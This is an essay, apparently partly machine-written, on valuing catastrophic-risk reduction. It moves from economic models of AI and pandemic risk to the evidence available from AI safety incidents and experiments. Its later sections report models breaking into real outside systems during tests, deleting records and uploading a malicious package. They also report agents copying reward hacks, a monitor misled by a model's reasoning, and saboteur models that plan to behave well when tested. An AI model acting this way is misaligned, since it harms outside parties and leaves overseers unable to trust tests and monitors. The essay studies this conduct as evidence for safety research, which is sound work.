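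They offer little support for the figure of 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but provides no evidence for it.

The argument is much stronger for pandemics, which account for over 90% of the itemised cost. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that severe have come about once a century, so this reduction would mean preventing a fifth of them. Unlike the case for the pandemic measures, the case for the AI measures depends on an unprecedented event, but those measures would cost at most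 $10 billion. By the same conservative arithmetic, they would need to lower the risk by only about 1 in 65,000 to justify that cost.

In economic models of AI risk, the best level of spending to reduce that risk is often much higher than current spending. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes a 1% risk of extinction, realised after ten years. It also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of this risk and that unlimited spending could remove half. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year, even with no weight on future generations. Because these inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best budget was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%.

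The zeros came from simulations with a low risk and ineffective spending. In Jones's main case, the best budget falls to zero if the spending is five times less effective or the risk is ten times smaller. The 65% is not the probability that spending is justified, because Jones chose the ranges and nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of AI safety research removes.

Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid even a risk of about 1%. But in their comparison the payment removes the risk entirely, which sets $f$ at 100%, a value nobody could claim for an actual programme.

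### Counting people who have not been born

Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the benefit they estimate, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Other authors count everyone who might ever live and get far larger numbers. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that many of these numbers are too high by several orders of magnitude.

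Programmes are hard to compare partly because a "0.1% reduction" in risk can mean a reduction of either 0.1 percentage points or a thousandth of the existing risk. For Shulman and Thornley's package, the first is worth $646 billion and the second about $12 billion.

Thorstad first challenges an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that $10^{16}$ people could live on Earth over the next billion years and concluded that lowering existential risk by one in 100 million is worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that the argument works only if the reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be below two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than many people who make such arguments think it is now. Lowering the total risk by one in 100 million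 therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that we can't control.

The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. If the risk of extinction is $r$ in every century, humanity can expect to survive another $(1-r)/r$ centuries, which is 99 if $r$ is 1% but only 4 if $r$ is 20%. Suppose a programme removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk and doesn't affect later ones. The expected number becomes

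$$\frac{1-(1-f)r}{r} = \frac{1-r}{r} + f$$

Removing a fraction $f$ of this century's risk adds $f$ centuries to humanity's expected future, whatever $r$ is. Removing a tenth therefore adds ten years. If $r$ is 20%, removing a tenth lowers the risk by two percentage points, and an evaluator who multiplied that reduction by a million-year future would count a gain of 20,000 years.

If the programme addresses only one danger, with risk $b$, the gain is $fb/r$ centuries, so the programme is less valuable when other risks are higher. Thorstad applied this to the estimate in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* for a $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the extinction risk from biology. In the most favourable of that paper's three models, the programme costs between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. With a total risk of 20% per century and an effect limited to this century,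 the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. That is still cheap for governments that value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, but more than the roughly $100 that Thorstad gives for the best global health charities. In the least favourable model, the cost is at least $60,000.

All this assumes that later centuries are as dangerous as this one. If the risk fell from 20% now to 0.1% in every later century, removing a tenth of this century's risk would add 2,000 years instead of ten. People who assign astronomical value to preventing extinction usually have to assume a similar fall in risk, but nobody can test a forecast of the risk in the year 3000.

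Thorstad's third objection is that the future population may be much smaller than the Earth could support. If birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, as one projection assumes, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. These objections are serious problems for calculations like Bostrom's, but they barely affect Shulman and Thornley's, because the $517 billion benefit to people now alive exceeds the cost on its own.

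### Losses with no upper limit

The calculations so far assign the catastrophe a finite loss. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some risks we have no good reason to do so. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved a "dismal theorem" under which the expected loss grows without limit.

One ingredient is a thick tail, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse, as in a power law. Weitzman showed that a thick tail can arise from limited knowledge alone. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, we estimate its width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for the chance that the curve is much wider than our estimate raises the probability we assign to extreme outcomes, and no finite amount of data removes this effect completely.

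The other ingredient is that money matters more to people the poorer they are. Let $c$ be consumption as a share of today's level, and suppose an extra dollar is worth $c^{-\alpha}$ times what it is worth today. With $\alpha = 2$, someone who has lost half their consumption values an extra dollar four times as much. A simplified version by Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, makes the probability of ending up near $c$ proportional to $c^k$, where a smaller $k$ means a thicker tail. The expected value of an extra dollar is then proportional to

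$$\int_0^1 c^{-\alpha}\, c^{k}\, dc, \quad\text{which is finite only if } \alpha < k+1$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $k = 3$, each further halving of consumption adds a quarter as much to the total as the one before, so the total converges. If $k = 0.5$ instead, each halving adds about 1.4 times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. A society that took this literally would give up almost everything to reduce the risk slightly.

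Weitzman didn't recommend unlimited spending to prevent a catastrophe. We can make the answer finite by assuming that consumption can't fall below some floor, but the answer then depends on the floor. Weitzman derives the floor from the value that society puts on its own survival, which nobody knows. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra dollar at that level is worth about 10,000 times what it is worth now. If the value is 1,000 times a year's consumption, an extra dollar at the floor is worth about a million times what it is worth now.

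Nordhaus replies that the theorem requires a very thick tail and a value of money that rises without limit, and doubts both conditions. If the value had no limit, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in $10^{20}$, and no real society would do that. Nordhaus estimated the tail from falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst. With an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if $\alpha$ were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But a country whose economy collapses can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid, so these figures may be a poor guide to a collapse of the whole world.

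In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a reply to an earlier version of the criticism, Weitzman noted that Nordhaus's own climate models use the kind of utility function that Nordhaus called extreme. He argued that if a reasonable change to that function transforms the result, the models' moderate policy advice is fragile too. Nordhaus seems to be right about the infinity, but Weitzman also seems to be right that the policy advice is fragile.

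Nordhaus points out that the theorem contains no policies. It concerns how bad the future might be, but a funder needs to know how much a programme would change it. If no programme could stop the largest asteroids, those asteroids shouldn't affect the funder's choice, however terrible their impact would be. When two programmes prevent the same catastrophe, $L$ cancels along with $p$, so the funder can rank them without knowing whether the loss is $50 quadrillion or a thousand times that.

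### Choosing what works under several models

When $p$ doesn't cancel, a funder may have to choose between programmes without agreed probabilities. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) says that decision scientists have no agreed method for dealing with uncertain catastrophes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking which interventions stay effective across a range of plausible conditions.

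Robust decision making, developed at the RAND Corporation, is a systematic way to do this. Analysts test each option in many modelled futures and look for options that do acceptably well in all or most of them, rather than the one that does best in the most likely future. They then identify the conditions in which a promising option fails, try to repair it, and work out how likely those conditions would have to be for another option to be better. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for droughts.

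In this simplified example, a foundation has a fixed budget for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and its advisers disagree about where the danger lies. The table uses invented numbers to show how much of the risk each option would remove if a given adviser were right.

| Option | Dangerous systems fail tests | Dangerous systems behave well only in tests | Thieves copy a system and remove its safeguards |
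|---|---|---|---|
| Better tests | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 6% | 5% | 0% |
| Security against theft | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Half on monitoring, half on security | 3% | 2.5% | 5% |

Suppose the foundation wants to remove at least 2% of the risk whichever adviser is right. Each of the first three options removes none of the risk in at least one column. Monitoring misses the target only in the last column, so the analysts move half the money to security. The combination meets the target in every column, though it isn't the best option in any of them.

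If each column accounts for a third of the total risk, the combination provides that protection but removes only 3.5% of the risk, while better tests remove 4%. If the other two columns account for equal shares, better tests remove more risk than the combination whenever the first column accounts for more than about 29% of the total. The advisers then need to agree only on whether the first column's share is above or below 29%, which may be easier than agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

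The analysts still need an estimate of $f$ for every cell, and those estimates are only as good as the evidence on each safeguard. The 2% minimum is also a judgement, and the combination would fail at 3%. Most seriously, the analysts can test an option only in models somebody has thought of. An option could pass in all of them and still fail because of something the models leave out, as the early ozone models left out the reactions on polar clouds.

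## Whether an AI catastrophe allows only one try

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. It includes training methods, tests for hidden flaws and ways of monitoring a system while it runs. Researchers can measure many of its effects directly, such as how often a model cheats on a task. But many of its funders have the larger aim of stopping an AI system from permanently taking control from humans. They can judge progress towards that aim only from failures that people survived and could correct, so the value of this evidence depends on how closely those failures resemble one that nobody could correct.

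### The argument that the last test happens only once

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for about two decades, thinks the resemblance is too weak to rely on. He and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers can safely test an alignment method only on systems too weak to take over, because a failure with a stronger one would leave nobody able to fix it. Developers will eventually have to rely on the method in a system that could take over. No earlier system will have been able to, so the method has to work the first time.

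In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares the problem to space flight. Engineers can't repair a probe in person, so NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept new software by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and no further update could reach the lander. NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during 11 months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth could have reproduced, and exploded when the engine restarted.

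The argument is consistent with developers learning some things in advance, though people often take it to mean that they can't learn anything. Yudkowsky accepts that NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes and that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without those lessons, but he says NASA had not learned enough. The argument also doesn't require every mistake to be fatal. In 1940 France could lose many skirmishes and carry on, but it couldn't redesign its border fortifications after the German army came through the gap in them.

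These examples show that careful people can fail at a first attempt, but not how often they do. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before the bad update. Germany's attack through the Ardennes was also a one-time gamble, and it succeeded. Estimating a base rate would require a list of first attempts that includes the successes.

### How much weaker systems can teach

Critics within the safety field mostly accept that some failures would be final, but they expect developers to be better prepared. The researcher Paul Christiano thinks developers will learn a lot about alignment from experiments and ordinary trial and error before any system can take over. If capability grows in steps, a system will probably try to deceive people before it can do so competently. Developers could then catch the attempt and study it.

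Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of extinction forecasts, give a different reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that institutions take decades to adopt powerful technologies, so people would have time to notice failures and to build defences that limit the damage from those they miss.

Some invented numbers show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an alignment method has 20 separate weaknesses, and each has a 90% chance of showing up in a system too weak to do irreversible harm. Developers would expect to find 18 of them in time, but the chance of finding all 20 is only

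$$0.9^{20} = 12\%$$

If each weakness has a 99% chance of showing up early, the chance of finding them all rises to 82%. In effect, Christiano replies that this percentage is high, and Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a missed weakness would probably not be fatal. Nobody has measured either probability, so two people can agree that weaker systems teach us a great deal and still disagree sharply about the risk.

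### Four break-ins during tests

Evidence of how such failures appear in practice comes from an assessment published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covers four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

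| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used one system's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The library removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
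| Internal research model | Broke into an outside organisation's system | The model stopped when it recognised that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried repeatedly to abandon an impossible task, then broke into an outside machine and changed its settings | The model used up its computing allowance |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the first three incidents. At the time, the company thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation. By September it had decided that this explanation relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own situation.

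Several experiments changed Anthropic's view. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also restarted the model just before it committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%. The model stopped using its original route only when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. Anthropic concluded that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that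 it pursued its task recklessly.

The incidents support the critics in one respect, because the models failed while they were too weak to do lasting damage and Anthropic could learn from the failures. During training, the company had tried giving Mythos 5 deliberately impossible tasks and rewarding it for accepting failure. It then dropped these tasks, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. After the incidents, it compared the released model with a version trained from the same starting point on a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the released model averaged 4.1 and the other version 2.8. The second version provides a real comparison group, though the comparison involves only one pair of training runs. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to drop the tasks.

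Yudkowsky's side can point to Anthropic's tests before the release, which found that versions with and without the tasks differed by no more than the usual variation between training runs. The company had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier models, yet the tests gave no warning of anything this severe. Developers had some of the relevant evidence but underestimated it until models broke into real systems. If the first severe case had been irreversible, they would have corrected that mistake too late.

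### What it would take to treat them as precursors

AI incidents are much harder to score than faults at nuclear plants. The US nuclear regulator can score the risk from a broken generator because it has compulsory fault reports, a record of how long plants have run and a model of each plant's paths to a meltdown.

Anthropic found these four incidents by searching its own records, and its July post encouraged other laboratories to do the same. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which staff found while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate report from the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and saw it take unauthorised actions online.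 A laboratory that searches less thoroughly will report fewer incidents and look safer, so to count precursors, laboratories would need to be required to report incidents, including those in internal tests, and to meet a minimum standard when searching for them.

The rate also depends on what counts as an opportunity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or 1 in 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search. The first three incidents involved six runs, or 1 in 23,500 of the transcripts in the original search. But very few of the runs searched combined an unsolvable task with an open connection and mixed signals about whether the target was real. When Anthropic simulated that combination, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. That is probably too high for ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. To calculate a useful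 rate, we would need to know how often deployed systems face similar conditions, and Anthropic says it doesn't know.

Even with a good count, analysts would have to agree on how such an incident could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task. An analyst who thinks a catastrophe requires a system with secret goals of its own would therefore score these incidents near zero. Another might score them much higher, thinking that a more capable system could cause a catastrophe by recklessly pursuing an ordinary task.

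They would also need common definitions. Anthropic counts the four Opus 4.7 runs as one incident, but another company might count four. Carpenter and colleagues point out that modern medicine took over a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count the harms of drugs.

AI incidents are easier to study than nuclear crises because researchers can replay them. The internal research model in the table stopped its attack when it recognised a real target. When Anthropic restarted the same model from that point, it backed away only about 5.5% of the time, so the escape was mostly luck. Hellman had to guess the equivalent probability for a Soviet submarine or a British general. The replays are imperfect, since another model simulates the outside world's responses, but they produce a number that other researchers can check.

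Researchers can also replay an incident with a safeguard added, much as nuclear analysts recalculate the risk from a power cut as if the plant had a third generator. The filters Anthropic uses to stop customers from launching cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents the company studied closely. A separate monitor, which reviews records afterwards for sabotage and reckless actions, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's steps, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same faulty argument had caused both the model's restraint and the monitor to fail, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have made the combination look far safer than it was.

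### Failures that happen often enough to count

Some kinds of AI misbehaviour are so common that researchers can study them with ordinary experiments. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid examined whether AI agents learn to cheat from each other. Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and chose the design and main outcome measure of each in advance.

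Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the test and to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

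The 90-point gap probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. It comes from teams of live agents, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat may well lead the next to cheat even without seeing the first cheat. Vaid removed this bias by planting the records and varying only the number of accepted cheats. One cheat then raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, a gap of 52 points. The starting rate was high partly because agents had read that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that sentence by itself led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat.

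An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

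These results are good enough for the averted-burden formula. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, of which 191 were free to act and the rest followed a set role. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, 30% of the free agents were cheating if honest ones stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings:

$$B = 191 \times (0.30 - 0.12) \approx 34$$

The warnings averted about 34 cheats per network in that round. There were only 12 networks, and agents in the same network influence one another, so the estimate is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent agents. But it is based on an observed rate and a comparison group, and anyone can repeat the experiment.

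Observing a real incident can't settle the same question. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which OpenAI's agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The paper says it isn't yet clear how strongly this behavior spread, because agents would have been unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

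The effects Vaid found don't always carry over, even to similar settings. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those shown an accepted cheat earlier broke the rule, compared with 32% of those who hadn't been. When a fresh agent took over using only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in 84 attempts, although another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and one kind of task, so 34 is a poor estimate for agents in general, although it is a good one for those networks.

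### Looking for a flaw that someone planted

Experiments can also measure how well people find a flaw that a model conceals, provided someone else knows what the flaw is. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could not examine the model's inner workings or its training data, failed. This suggests that such access matters, though only one team lacked it, so that team's skill or luck could also explain the result.

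In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two others without that training. An automated system produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to judge them, and got all five right. Someone guessing at random would get all five right 1 time in 32.

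The automated system's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The system had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour, hid that evidence. The human auditor found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A company that relied on the averages would have released two saboteurs, and would have had no way of knowing it had missed them if the flaws had not been planted.

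Treutlein and colleagues did not train their models to hide the sabotage, so the result is closer to a minimum standard than to proof that audits work. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which uses another model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58%.

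For every 100 hidden flaws of this kind, the tool would therefore expose about 22 more. The experiment also showed that adjusting a model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3%. Nobody could have learned this from an audit of an ordinary model, because the true answer is unknown in that case.

The benefit of a tool depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the flaw. The best tool exposed over 80% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The benefit was much smaller for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and it largely disappeared when the researchers had also trained those models against confessing with the stronger of two methods. A dangerous flaw in a future system might arise in some other way, in which case these success rates would not apply.

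### From tested systems to dangerous ones

A funder deciding between safety programmes needs the fraction of catastrophic risk that each would remove. Suppose a training method cuts reckless behaviour by 60% in current models. If recklessness accounts for a quarter of the risk of catastrophe, and there is a 50% chance that the method works equally well in a system able to cause one (and otherwise has no effect), the fraction is

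$$0.60 \times 0.25 \times 0.50 = 7.5\%$$

If the chance of transfer is 5%, it falls to 0.75%. The experiment estimates only the 60%. Repeating it with more models and tasks would make that estimate more precise, but wouldn't reduce the funder's uncertainty about the other two numbers.

A safety method transfers to a more capable system only if the same mechanism operates there. This seems plausible when researchers understand why the method works. If a model cheats because its training rewarded cheating, for example, removing the reward should also help a stronger model trained in the same way. Transfer is less plausible for an audit that works because current models are bad at hiding things, since that weakness may disappear as models improve.

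The model must also behave in the test as it would outside it. Anthropic ran its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident on two newer models, and the share of runs with severe harm fell from 82% to 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the newer models had correctly written that their surroundings were simulated. We can't tell from the test whether they would have behaved well on the real internet or mistaken it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

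A system that wanted to pass could create the opposite problem, by behaving well only when it recognised a test. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs reasoned that if a request was a test, refusing to break the rules might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. Suppose 10% of new models would do serious harm in real use, and a test exposes 80% of those that don't recognise it. If none of them recognises it, the chance that a model is harmful after passing is

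$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} = 2.2\%$$

If harmful models recognise the test 90% of the time and behave well when they do, they pass 92% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance that a model is harmful only from 10% to 9.3%. Running 100 more tests wouldn't help much if the model recognised all of them by the same clue.

Developers can collect some evidence about transfer by predicting, before each new model is ready, how well an existing method will work on it. If the method worked on nine successive generations, Laplace's rule would give it a 10-in-11 chance of working on the tenth. Such results would be useful, and a method that failed on the second generation would be a poor choice for a funder worried about the last. But the rule assumes that the tenth generation is another draw from the same process. If that generation is the first that could take over, it may also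 be the first with something to gain from behaving well until nobody can stop it, and the nine earlier successes would not have tested the method against a model with that incentive.
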